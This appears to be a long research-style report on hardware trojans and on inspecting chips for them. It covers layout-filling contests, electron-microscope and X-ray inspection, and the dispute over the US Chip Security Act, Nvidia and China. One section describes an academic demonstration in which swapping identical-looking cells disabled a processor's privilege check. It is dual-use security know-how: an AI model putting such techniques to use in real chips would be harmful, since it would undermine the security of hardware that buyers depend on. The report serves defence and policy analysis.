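Knechtel and colleagues conclude that neither side has a clear advantage. The figures refute the earlier belief that a full enough layout leaves no room for a trojan, but the 84% probably overstates the attackers' advantage. The red team kept working until November 2023, while the blue teams submitted their final layouts in March and had no chance to respond. The 84% also relies partly on a rule of thumb about which violations are repairable, since the red team did not repair all of them.

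The organisers also told the attackers which flip-flops held sensitive data and what the timing limits were, information that a real foundry employee might have to work out. Nobody manufactured the altered chips or tested whether an inspector would find the trojans. The contest therefore measured how hard it is to fit a trojan into a layout, but provides little evidence of how hard it is to hide one afterwards.

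A large AI chip would be harder to fill than these small circuits. If 5% of an 800-square-millimetre chip were empty, the 40 square millimetres of free area would be enough for about three million triggers the size of the one in A2. Much of that area would be in gaps too small to use, but an attacker needs only one that is large enough. The designer could concentrate on filling the space around the most sensitive circuits, although A2's wires can reach some distance across a chip.

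A full layout may even be a disadvantage for a foreign state that distrusts the designer, because the extra logic comes from the designer and an inspector would have to establish what all of it does. A full layout also doesn't protect against trojans that need no space, such as Becker's dopant changes or swapping one cell for another that looks identical.

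## 2017 to 2026: Photographing chips and comparing them with their layouts

Since a designer cannot reliably keep a foundry from fitting a trojan into a layout, anyone who distrusts the foundry has to examine the finished chip. The most direct way is to open it, photograph its circuits and compare the photographs with the layout. This can reveal a trojan without triggering it, because a dormant trojan takes up as much space as an active one. It also avoids the main weakness of power fingerprinting, which is that an extra gate is harder to detect on a larger chip.

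This kind of inspection addresses only the silicon claim, that the manufactured chip matches its layout. The inspector needs the layout, and the inspection destroys the chip. According to *Patentstreit* (von Rekowski, 2026), researchers at a Fraunhofer institute in Munich already do similar work, exposing chips one layer at a time and reconstructing their circuits to look for patent infringement as well as tampering.

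### From a chip to a list of suspect cells

Puschner, Moos and colleagues documented their procedure unusually well in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). They examined only a chip's lowest layer, which contains the standard cells. The wiring lies above the cells, so the quickest way to reach them is from the back.

A computer-controlled milling machine first cuts away material from the back of the chip. Choline hydroxide then etches away more silicon until the underside of the cells is exposed. A scanning electron microscope photographs this surface as a grid of tiles, each overlapping its neighbours by 10%. The four chips in the study took several thousand tiles in total. Software matches the overlapping strips and stitches the tiles into one large image.

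To align the image with the layout, the software then reads the position, size and type of every cell from the GDSII file and lays this map over the image. The photographs are mirrored because they show the chip from behind, and they may be rotated. Stitching errors also turn the rectangular chip into a slight trapezoid. A perspective transformation, the same operation that straightens a photo of a page taken at an angle, corrects for this. The alignment must be precise because the average cell on the densest chip in the study covered about 0.66 square micrometres.

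Once the photograph and the layout line up, the software cuts out a small image of each cell. If the layout lists the cell as filler, the software looks for vias, the small metal plugs that connect a cell to the wiring. Vias show up as bright spots, and a filler cell that has them is probably a logic cell somebody added. If the layout lists a logic cell, the software compares its image with a reference image of the same cell type, a method called template matching. If a cell listed as a NAND gate doesn't look like the reference NAND gate, the software flags it as suspicious.

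The reference image comes from the chip under inspection, so the inspector does not need a separate clean chip. In theory an attacker could avoid detection by replacing every cell of a given type, but the chip would then almost certainly stop working.

### Forty changes on four chips

Puschner and colleagues tested the procedure on four chips that Thorben Moos had designed as a doctoral student, made at the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm nodes. The team could not add trojans to chips that already existed, so Moos changed the design files instead (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, 2023). For the comparison, the resulting mismatch is equivalent to one caused by a foundry departing from the layout.

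Moos made ten changes for each chip, at random positions. In four places the chip had a logic cell where the altered file showed filler, and in six it had a different logic cell of the same size. The colleagues who searched for the changes did not know where they were. The results were:

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area inspected | 2.089 mm² | 1.848 mm² | 1.052 mm² | 0.962 mm² |
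| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Analysis time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

In total, they found 37 of 40 changes among 3.41 million cells, with 517 false alarms, or about one per 6,600 cells. A person can dismiss many of the false alarms by looking at the image. Dust and debris caused 161 of them. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck or hair can hide a row of cells, so working in a clean room would help.

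This is much better evidence than most trojan detection studies provide, because the searchers worked blind on real chips. The weak point is the 28 nm chip, where they missed three of the six replaced cells. With so few replacements, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 12% to 88%.

A real trojan might be easier to find than these single-cell changes, because an inspector only has to notice one of its cells. If a trojan replaced five cells and the inspector had an independent 50% chance of missing each one, all five would escape notice only about 3% of the time. But the misses would not be independent if the attacker chose replacements that look like the originals. Moos's changes were random, so they don't show how often an inspector would miss replacements chosen this way.

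The team suspected that poor images had caused the misses, and suggested better microscopes and machine learning. They published their photographs and altered layout files as *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, which let others test that explanation.

### Cells that look alike and do opposite things

Dorschel and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2023 study, used these images to find out whether some cells are indistinguishable. For each type of cell, they selected 50 photographs from the same chip, aligned them, and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. This removed dust and noise, leaving a map of that type's vias.

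They then compared the maps of every pair of cell types that have the same width but different functions. The similarity score is the number of via positions the two cells share, divided by the number of distinct via positions across both. A score of 1 means the via patterns are identical. For example, if two cells have 16 distinct via positions between them and share 12, the score is 0.75.

Most pairs are easy to tell apart. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 at the three older nodes and 0.5 at 28 nm. But three of the four cell libraries contained at least one identical pair:

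| Node | Identical pairs | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 1 | XOR and XNOR |
| 65 nm | 0 (highest score 0.97) | XOR and XNOR |
| 40 nm | 1 | Constant 1 and constant 0 |
| 28 nm | 5 | Four pairs of inverter and buffer, one of XOR and XNOR |

An XOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate outputs 1 if they are the same. A buffer passes its input on unchanged, and an inverter flips it. In each identical-looking pair, one cell gives the opposite output of the other, so Dorschel and colleagues call these pairs "invisible inversions". An attacker can swap the cells without moving any wires and has many places to do it, since the 28 nm chip contained 5,379 copies of the affected XOR cell.

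Sharper photographs of the same kind would not help with these pairs, because the averaging has already removed the noise. Photographing the lowest wiring layer from the front might distinguish some look-alike cells, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to show little or no difference between XOR and XNOR. Imaging the dopants could in principle distinguish some of the cells, but imaging a whole die this way would be expensive.

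They predict that even denser nodes will have more look-alikes, because tighter cells have more regular patterns. The prediction is plausible but rests on one 28 nm library, with no data from the much denser nodes used for AI chips.

### A better detector, tested on easy changes

Dorschel and colleagues also wrote a new detector. The 2023 software flags a cell that looks unlike its reference image, but the new detector flags a cell only if another type of cell fits the photograph better than the type in the layout. A speck of dust that resembles a via usually doesn't cause an alarm, because it makes the photograph fit every type slightly worse.

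The new detector found all 24 replaced cells from the 2023 study, including the three that the original software had missed:

| Replaced cells only | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed in 2023 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Missed by the new detector | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| False alarms in 2023 | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| False alarms from the new detector | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

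The false alarms at 65 nm come from bright blotches in the photographs that the detector mistakes for vias. Template matching works better on such images, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods. They write that the new detector raises fewer false alarms on three of the four chips, but their own figures show a reduction on only two.

The result supports the earlier hope that better software could catch the missed changes without better photographs. It is weaker evidence about real trojans, because the researchers developed the detector on the same images they tested it on. A perfect score on six cells at 28 nm is also compatible with a true miss rate of up to 39%, and the test left out the 16 filler changes.

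More importantly, none of Moos's random replacements happened to be an invisible inversion. Dorschel and colleagues tested this separately by treating every cell from the most similar pairs as if it had been swapped. For the identical pairs at 28 nm, the new detector missed a large share of the swaps. The detector could instead flag every such cell as suspicious, but this would raise thousands of false alarms.

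### A processor backdoor from two swapped cells

To show what an attacker could do with these pairs, Dorschel and colleagues built a backdoor into Ibex, an open-source processor. A small group of gates in the processor checks whether the running program has enough privilege for what it is trying to do. In a 28 nm version, swapping two inverters and buffers made this check always pass. In a 65 nm version, three swaps between XOR and XNOR had the same effect. Any program could then read secret keys or change protected settings.

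This change is tiny compared with the 959 extra gates in King and colleagues' processor, and unlike A2 it adds no cells. Dorschel and colleagues completed and simulated both layouts and checked that they followed the manufacturing rules. They did not need to have the chips made, and did not, because the 2023 photographs already showed what nearly all of the cells would look like.

The backdoor has no trigger, so anyone who tests whether an ordinary program can read protected memory will discover it immediately. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that a version with a trigger would need many more replaced cells. The 65 nm version is also less well hidden than the 28 nm one, because the 65 nm library has no identical pairs. Their detector missed about half of the swaps for the two hardest 65 nm pairs. If it missed each of the backdoor's three swaps independently at that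 rate, it would miss all three only about one time in eight.

Photographs and ordinary tests therefore work well together, because an attacker needs a trigger to pass the tests and can build it only from the few kinds of swap that don't show up in the photographs. It is unclear how hard it is to build a rare trigger entirely out of invisible inversions. Nobody has shown that it is impossible, but the Ibex backdoor does not have such a trigger.

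### Banning the look-alikes

The designer can remedy this before manufacture with little overhead. Dorschel and colleagues configured their layout software to avoid the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs at 28 nm. Combinations of other cells can perform the same functions. For the Ibex processor, this increased the area by 0.013%, the delay by 0.047% and the power use by 0.022%.

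An attacker at the foundry can still use the banned cells, but each would have to replace a cell whose via pattern is different, so an inspector could see the swap. Dorschel and colleagues also ask the companies that create cell libraries to give every cell type its own pattern, so individual designers would not have to deal with the problem.

The ban does nothing for existing chips. It also still allows pairs that differ by a single via, which the detector tells apart much better, but not perfectly. The overhead figures come from one small processor, and a large AI chip with tighter timing might have somewhat higher overhead. Even so, the overhead is too low to be a good reason for an AI chip designer to skip this step.

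All of this assumes an attacker who only replaces cells with others from the same library. A foundry that cooperates in the attack could also, for example, change dopants or draw new cells that imitate the originals. Dorschel and colleagues write that "no practical defenses are feasible" against an attacker without such restrictions. This is their judgement, which they don't prove, and it may be too pessimistic about individual techniques, since Sugawara and colleagues have photographed dopants. But each additional kind of change requires another kind of inspection. Photographs of the lowest layer also cannot show whether somebody rerouted a wire higher up.

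### The same inspection on an AI processor

Puschner and colleagues concluded that their method could scale to large chips if the images were good enough. Imaging 0.962 square millimetres of their 28 nm chip took 36 hours. An AI processor of 800 square millimetres is about 832 times as large, so imaging it at the same pace would take roughly 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years on one microscope running day and night.

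The 360 false alarms would become about 300,000. If a person needed a minute to check each one, checking them all would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Using the new detector for the replaced cells would reduce this to about 90,000 alarms and 1,500 hours.

These figures assume that the large chip has the same density of cells throughout, that the microscope runs at the same settings without stopping, and that false alarms are as common per square millimetre as in the study. They also assume that somebody can thin an 800-square-millimetre die evenly enough to photograph all of it, although the largest area in the study was about two square millimetres. The memory in an AI processor might be easier to check because its structure is repetitive.

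The pace is also uncertain. It ranged from about 12 hours per square millimetre on the 65 nm chip to 50 hours on the 40 nm chip, so it depends on more than circuit density. At those rates, the AI processor would take between 10,000 and 40,000 hours.

A denser node would be harder to inspect because its smaller features require smaller pixels, and halving the width of a pixel quadruples the number of pixels. If the inspector needs pixels one nanometre wide and the microscope spends two microseconds on each, one square millimetre has a trillion pixels and takes 23 days. The whole processor would take about 51 years and produce 800 terabytes of images at one byte per pixel. A denser node would also have more cells per square millimetre, which would probably cause more false alarms.

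A hundred microscopes could finish the 30,000-hour job in less than two weeks and the 51-year job in about six months, but they cannot all work on the same die. The inspector could cut the die into pieces, which would destroy the cells along the cuts, or photograph a different part of each of a hundred dice. Using a hundred dice would work for a trojan in the masks, which appears on every die, but it could miss one that the foundry put on only some of them. Some microscopes are designed specifically for photographing chips, but Puschner and colleagues did not use one.

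Better software would mainly reduce the number of false alarms. If it worked with rougher photographs, it could also shorten the imaging, because the microscope could spend less time on each pixel. Computing power is a minor obstacle. The slowest step of Dorschel and colleagues' analysis took 20 hours on a laptop for the 28 nm chip. The same step would take about 17,000 laptop hours for the AI processor, or under a day on a thousand such laptops.

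An inspector could save far more time by photographing only part of the chip. At the 28 nm pace, photographing one square millimetre around the location check and its signing key would take about 37 hours. The images might be enough to show that the foundry had not swapped any cells in the governance logic, except for swaps with look-alike cells. They could not show that the chip contains nothing else, because a hidden function could be anywhere on the other 799 square millimetres.

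### X-ray images from particle accelerators

X-rays can pass through a chip, so in principle they can show the cells and all the wiring above them while the chip's layers stay in place. As in a hospital CT scan, a computer combines images from many angles into a three-dimensional picture. But no X-ray lens can focus sharply enough to show a modern transistor.

Ptychography, which the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* (2024) describes, doesn't need such a lens. Researchers move the sample through an X-ray beam in tiny steps, so that the spots the beam hits overlap. At each step, a detector records the pattern of scattered X-rays. Because of the overlap, each part of the sample affects several patterns, which gives an algorithm enough information to reconstruct a sharp image. Repeating this from many angles produces a three-dimensional image.

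The best results come from synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that produce very intense X-rays. In 2017, a team led by Mirko Holler at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland made three-dimensional images of chips with a resolution of 14.6 nanometres, according to Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution*. The imaging itself did no damage, but the team first had to cut a pillar 11 micrometres wide out of the chip, because the beam needs access from every side.

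In 2019 the institute's researchers avoided the need for a pillar by tilting a flat chip and rotating it in the beam, a method called laminography. They reached a resolution of 18.9 nanometres on a chip made at the 16 nm node. They could also take an overview and then zoom in on a chosen region, which would suit an inspector examining one block.

The record resolution, set in 2024, is 4 nanometres, on a piece of a commercial chip less than 5 micrometres wide. The team had been stuck near 15 nanometres for years until they noticed that shorter exposures produced sharper patterns, because the X-ray beam was wobbling slightly. They switched to a faster detector that took many short exposures at each point, and wrote an algorithm that worked out where the beam had been in each exposure and added up only those that matched.

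Collecting the data for this one piece took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024), although a synchrotron upgrade could in theory reduce that to one hour. A pillar of that width covers at most about 20 square micrometres of the chip, so an 800-square-millimetre processor would yield about 40 million pillars. Scanning them all at one hour each would take more than 4,000 years.

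Batey, Rau and Cipiccia (2022) describe a faster scan in *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography*. They scanned a cube 20 micrometres across in less than three hours at a British synchrotron. At that pace, a circuit block 100 micrometres on each side would take about three days, which is practical, but the entire processor would take almost 700 years.

Physics World's 2017 article predicted much faster progress. The Swiss team could then image an area 5 micrometres square in just under a minute, and areas 0.5 millimetres square, 10,000 times as large, were expected to take no longer soon afterwards. At that speed, one pass over an 800-square-millimetre processor would take about 53 hours. The predicted time is probably for a view from a single angle, in which case a three-dimensional image would need several hundred passes. With 300 passes, the scan would take almost two years, which is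 comparable to the time an electron microscope needs, but it would cover every layer.

Recent work has not reached that point. In *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS*, Holler (2026) gives the Swiss instrument's resolution as still 4 nanometres. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz (2025) say one advantage of X-rays over electron microscopes is that they can image fully intact dies. An inspector would want to scan an intact die, but the 4-nanometre record came from a tiny piece of one.

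### X-ray images in an ordinary laboratory

Few inspectors have access to a synchrotron, so researchers at NIST have built an X-ray microscope that fits in a laboratory. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes the instrument, which is based on an ordinary scanning electron microscope. The researchers coat the back of the chip with a thin layer of platinum and aim the electron beam at the coating. The platinum emits X-rays from a spot roughly 100 nanometres wide, which pass through the circuit to a detector about 25 centimetres away. Because the circuit is only about 10 micrometres from the spot, its image is magnified 25,000 times.

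Researchers using a new detector scanned about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a chip in just over ten hours, compared with about 240 hours for the same region with the old detector. Their analysis suggests that the new detector could have produced an image of similar quality in less than two hours. The resolution was 75 to 80 nanometres, good enough to show wires 160 nanometres wide.

That is a large improvement in speed, but the chip was made at the 130 nm node, and the resolution is far too low to image the cells of an AI chip. The method is also partly destructive, because the researchers thinned the chip from both sides until only six layers of circuitry and less than nine micrometres of silicon remained.

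The table shows how long the X-ray methods would take to scan 800 square millimetres with one instrument, if somebody could prepare the samples:

| Method | Resolution | Region scanned | Time for that region | Time for 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchrotron, 2022 | Not compared here | 20 × 20 µm | Under 3 hours | About 700 years |
| Synchrotron, 2024 | 4 nm | Under 5 µm wide | 40 hours | About 190,000 years |
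| Synchrotron, 2024, after the upgrade (in theory) | 4 nm | Under 5 µm wide | 1 hour | About 4,600 years |
| Laboratory, 2026 | 75 to 80 nm | About 25 × 10 µm | Just over 10 hours | About 3,700 years |

X-rays are therefore more useful for examining a small area, for example to follow the wires around a cell that looks suspicious under the electron microscope. They would also reveal rerouted wires that don't show in photographs from the back. Dopants would probably remain invisible, because they make up so little of the silicon that they barely change how it absorbs X-rays.

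### Infrared light through the back of a chip

Silicon blocks visible light but lets some infrared light through, so an infrared camera can photograph a chip's circuits from the back without anyone cutting into the silicon. The engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang developed a way to do this with chips already in their packages. The chip still works afterwards, so a buyer could examine every chip in a shipment instead of destroying a few.

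According to *Researchers Spot Silicon-Level Hardware Trojans in Chips* (2023), Huang's method does not have the resolution to check individual cells. Infrared light that passes through silicon has a wavelength of more than a micrometre, while the average cell on the 28 nm chip in the 2023 study was about 0.8 micrometres across. A whole cell therefore appears as little more than a blur, and a swapped buffer or an added A2 trigger would not show up.

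An infrared image can still show the size and position of large blocks. That should be enough to detect a substituted chip, or perhaps an extra block of many thousands of gates. The inspector needs access to the back of the silicon, which may mean first removing a heat sink or part of the package.

Designers could make infrared inspection more informative by adding optical markers to the chip. Dorschel and colleagues cite proposals to put tiny metal structures in each cell so that every cell type looks different, or to give filler cells distinctive optical features. An inspector could then check individual cells without destroying the chip. But as with on-chip detectors, an attacker at the foundry could tamper with the markers, for example by giving a replacement cell the original's marker.

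## 2024 to 2026: The dispute over mandated mechanisms in AI chips

Photographs of a chip's cells can help a designer catch a dishonest foundry, but in the political dispute over AI chips the main suspects are the designer and its government. China has questioned whether chips from Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI processors, contain backdoors. Nvidia denies that they do and has warned American politicians against mandating backdoors. Supporters of the main American bill reply that it does not require any.

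### Which proposals need new circuits

A location check only shows where a chip is, but other proposals would let someone stop it from working. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed operating licences that a chip's owner would have to renew regularly. One way to build this is to give the chip a counter that runs down as it works. If the counter reaches zero, the chip slows down or stops. To refill it, the owner loads a message containing the chip's serial number, a new allowance and a digital signature from the vendor or a regulator. The chip checks the signature against a key stored inside it. The chip also has to record which licences it has already used, so that the owner can't reuse them.

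A third kind of proposal would require chips to report their usage. The chip or its firmware counts, for example, how many operations it performs or how many other chips it works with, then signs the record. The report can't stop the chip, but it reveals more about the owner's business than the chip's location does.

| Measure | What it adds to the chip | Does it need new silicon? |
|---|---|---|
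| On-site inspection | Nothing | No |
| Location check | Code that signs challenges | Probably not on recent AI chips |
| Usage report | Code that counts and signs | Not for basic reports |
| Expiring licence | A signature check, a protected counter and a way to slow or stop the chip | Only if the chip lacks a counter that the owner can't reset |

The last column also depends on who owns the chip. Firmware may be enough to track a company that wants to obey the rules. A government with its own laboratory could try to alter the firmware or extract the key, and resisting those attacks would probably require new circuits. A stronger mechanism therefore gives a foreign buyer more to inspect. An inspection visit doesn't change the chip, a firmware update affects only the firmware claim, and new circuits affect the layout and silicon claims as well.

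### The Chip Security Act

Bill Huizenga, a Republican representative from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original text (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) broadly defines a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". It also gives a commercial reason for the bill, that the government could relax some export controls and allow larger shipments to partner countries if such mechanisms help detect smuggling.

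Companies would have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, if they had credible information that someone had moved a chip or tampered with it. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the bill would also order a study of additional mechanisms that could check what a chip was computing, reduce its performance or shut it down.

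Under one clause, officials may not read the bill as requiring anything that could make a chip work less well. The clause gives two examples: kill switches, and geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes this clause in a reply to critics.

The clause on kill switches only prevents officials from using the Act to demand one. A vendor could still add a kill switch voluntarily, and Congress could require one in another law. The Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, therefore overstates the clause when it writes that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. It is also unclear how the clause fits with the study. If the Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes the study correctly, the bill ordered officials to consider the same kind of mechanism that it declined to require.

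### China summons Nvidia over the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain the security risks of the H20, a less powerful AI chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. About two weeks earlier, Nvidia had announced that Washington would let it resume sales of the chip. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and that unnamed American experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It told Nvidia to submit documents about possible vulnerabilities and backdoors.

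The regulator published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either. The bill shows what some American politicians wanted future chips to do, but it is not evidence about the H20, which Nvidia was already selling when Huizenga introduced the bill. Congress had not passed the bill either. The regulator also had reasons to cast doubt on the H20 whether or not the chip was safe. China wants its companies to buy domestic AI chips, and a security complaint gives it leverage in trade negotiations.

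Even so, the underlying concern is reasonable, because China could not check the H20 against its design.

### Nvidia's statement

Nvidia responded in August 2025 with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company wrote that its processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argued that a built-in kill switch would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and a gift to hackers, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car.

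Nvidia wanted its post to convince Chinese customers that the H20 was safe and to persuade American lawmakers to drop the idea of mandatory controls, both of which would help its sales. The company recommends independent validation in general but names no outside laboratory that has examined the H20, so a buyer has only Nvidia's word that the chip has no backdoor.

Much of the dispute runs together three things that a buyer would want to keep apart:

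- **A declared kill switch** is a function that the buyer knows about, such as a licence that expires. The buyer can refuse it, negotiate over who controls it or pay less for the chip.
- **An exploitable flaw** is a mistake that lets an attacker do something the designer did not intend. The vendor can often fix it, and both the vendor and the buyer normally want it fixed.
- **A hidden function** is one that somebody put in deliberately and did not declare. The buyer cannot negotiate over it, and whoever put it there wants it to stay.

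A declared kill switch with a badly protected key is also an exploitable flaw, because a thief with the key could shut down every chip that accepts it. But evidence of a declared function, a flaw or a backdoor is not evidence of the other two. Nvidia's post cites Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws that could let a program read data it should not have had access to. The joint response by companies and governments shows how they treat accidental flaws, but it is not an argument against a function that a buyer knowingly accepts. The Chinese regulator also blurred the distinction by asking about vulnerabilities and backdoors in the same request. Nvidia could truthfully deny having added a backdoor and still be selling a chip with serious flaws.

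### The Clipper chip comparison

Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) promoted in 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls but left the government a way to listen. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy of that key. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted so that investigators with both halves of the chip's key could recover it. The chip at the other end decrypted the call only if a 16-bit checksum in this block was correct.

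In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed how to defeat this. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could generate random blocks until the receiving chip accepted one, after about 65,536 attempts on average. The call would then be strongly encrypted, but the government would have no usable key.

Nvidia writes that the flaws in Clipper could have let malicious parties tamper with the system. Blaze's attack let users tamper with it to escape surveillance, but did not help strangers listen to their calls. The attack is better evidence that a government mechanism can be evaded than that it will let hackers in. A location check could also be evaded if a smuggler found a way to fake the chip's replies.

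The Clipper chip is more relevant to whether outsiders can inspect a mandated mechanism. The NSA kept its encryption algorithm secret, and the manufacturer built the chip to resist reverse engineering. Five outside cryptographers reviewed the algorithm for the government and found no serious weakness, but everyone else had to trust their review until the government published the algorithm in 1998.

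The Action Fund gives three reasons why the comparison with Clipper fails. A location check could be a software update, whereas Clipper was new hardware. The check would not read anyone's data. And companies would run it openly, while the NSA's program was classified. These are good answers if the mandate stops at a location check, but they would not cover a mechanism that inspected the chip's workload, one of the additions Congress considered studying.

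### From the committee to the defence bill

Later versions of the bill made it clearer that a mechanism need not be on the chip. A July 2025 draft in the House Rules Committee's files added periodic on-site audits to the definition of a mechanism. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to WTFVote's *Chip Security Act*.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version of the bill. Under that version, exported chips would need, within a year of enactment, a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them, "to the maximum extent practicable". The original bill allowed 180 days. The committee's definition of a mechanism includes ping-based location checks and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the customer's approved site. The Commerce Department would decide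 which to require.

The techniques must also be feasible on the day the Act becomes law. That makes new circuits unlikely in the first round, since designing and manufacturing a new AI chip takes years. They could come in a second round, but that might not arrive until four years after the Act, because the Commerce Department would have two years to assess "enhanced" mechanisms and up to two more to require them. The original bill obliged the department to require any mechanisms it judged appropriate, while the committee's version only allows it to.

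FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, notes that the committee's version still has a clause to ensure that required mechanisms do not affect how chips function. That version also exempts chips exported for purposes other than AI.

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The association represents companies, including Nvidia, that would have to pay for the mechanisms and might lose customers over them. Its objection was about whether tracking would work, rather than whether it might hide something else.

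By July 2026, senators planned to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, along with two other bills that would restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment. A news report in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) called this "a big win for China hawks". China's government objected to the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). That objection is about trade and does not depend on whether any chip contains a backdoor.

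### What Nvidia said in private and then did in public

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) summarises a November 2026 interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic representative who cosponsors the bill. Foster recalled the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account.

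Nvidia's own product supports Foster's account, which would be weak evidence alone because Foster wants the bill to pass. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data centre processors and lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. The results feed into audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

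This largely answers the industry association's objection, at least for customers who cooperate, but it does not show that the tool would work against an owner who tries to deceive it. A smuggler might not run the tool at all, and the missing report would then be the only warning.

The decision is also in tension with Nvidia's 2025 statement that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", because Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for the neoclouds. It is still declared software and not a hidden circuit, so calling it a backdoor would be wrong. But Nvidia now requires some customers to run a tool whose results reach the US government, which is the sort of arrangement the Chinese regulator said it feared.

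At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls. The same day, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

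*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not yet law, and the final text of the defence bill was due within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably pass with this year's bill, though the wording on kill switches could still change. If the one-year deadline survives, the first mechanisms would be due around the end of 2027.

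### The critics' argument, step by step

The worry that a mandate could conceal a trojan combines points from several critics. Nvidia warns about controls that somebody could operate remotely, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy about new vulnerabilities, and the Chinese regulator about what the United States might want. Their concerns fit together as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

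1. A mandate puts logic on every exported chip that has special privileges and that somebody can reach over a network.
2. The state that orders this logic has a motive to add functions it does not declare.
3. The secrecy that protects the logic from tampering also keeps inspectors out.
4. Outsiders therefore cannot tell the declared functions from undeclared ones.

A mandate would not require new logic in the chip if the Commerce Department accepted on-site audits instead. The Action Fund says the bill allows such options for data centres that are deliberately cut off from the internet. However, a foreign buyer cannot count on them, because the department chooses which mechanisms are acceptable.

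A location check in software needs a signing key and a network connection, but the Action Fund points out that recent AI processors already have both. They can prove their configuration to a distant server, and their owners already collect data on power use and temperature. The mandate would therefore add a new use for an existing channel. The Action Fund goes too far when it says that such software could not affect the chip's operation. That is how the software is supposed to behave, but somebody would have to check the firmware claim that a particular update does only what it is supposed to do.

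It also says that the owner would control the software. This is reassuring for an honest buyer but makes the check less useful against a dishonest one, because an owner with full control could switch it off. To prevent that, the vendor would have to take some control away from the owner, which would make the critics' first premise more accurate.

The second premise is plausible for any major power. The US government once tried, with Clipper, to build access for itself into a commercial product, although it did so openly. The Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024. Smuggling on that scale gives the government a strong reason to want more control than a location check provides, but a motive is not evidence that anyone has acted on it. A hidden function would also carry a large risk for the United States, because its discovery could drive foreign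 buyers to Chinese chips.

The third premise conflates keeping a key secret with keeping a design secret. A location check depends on a secret signing key, but its design can be public. Cryptographers generally prefer public designs because outsiders can find mistakes in them. Publishing the code that receives and signs a challenge would not help anyone forge a reply. Physical protection of the key is harder to reconcile with inspection, because vendors may encrypt firmware, remove test ports or disguise circuits to stop an owner from extracting the key, and each of these measures also hinders an inspector.

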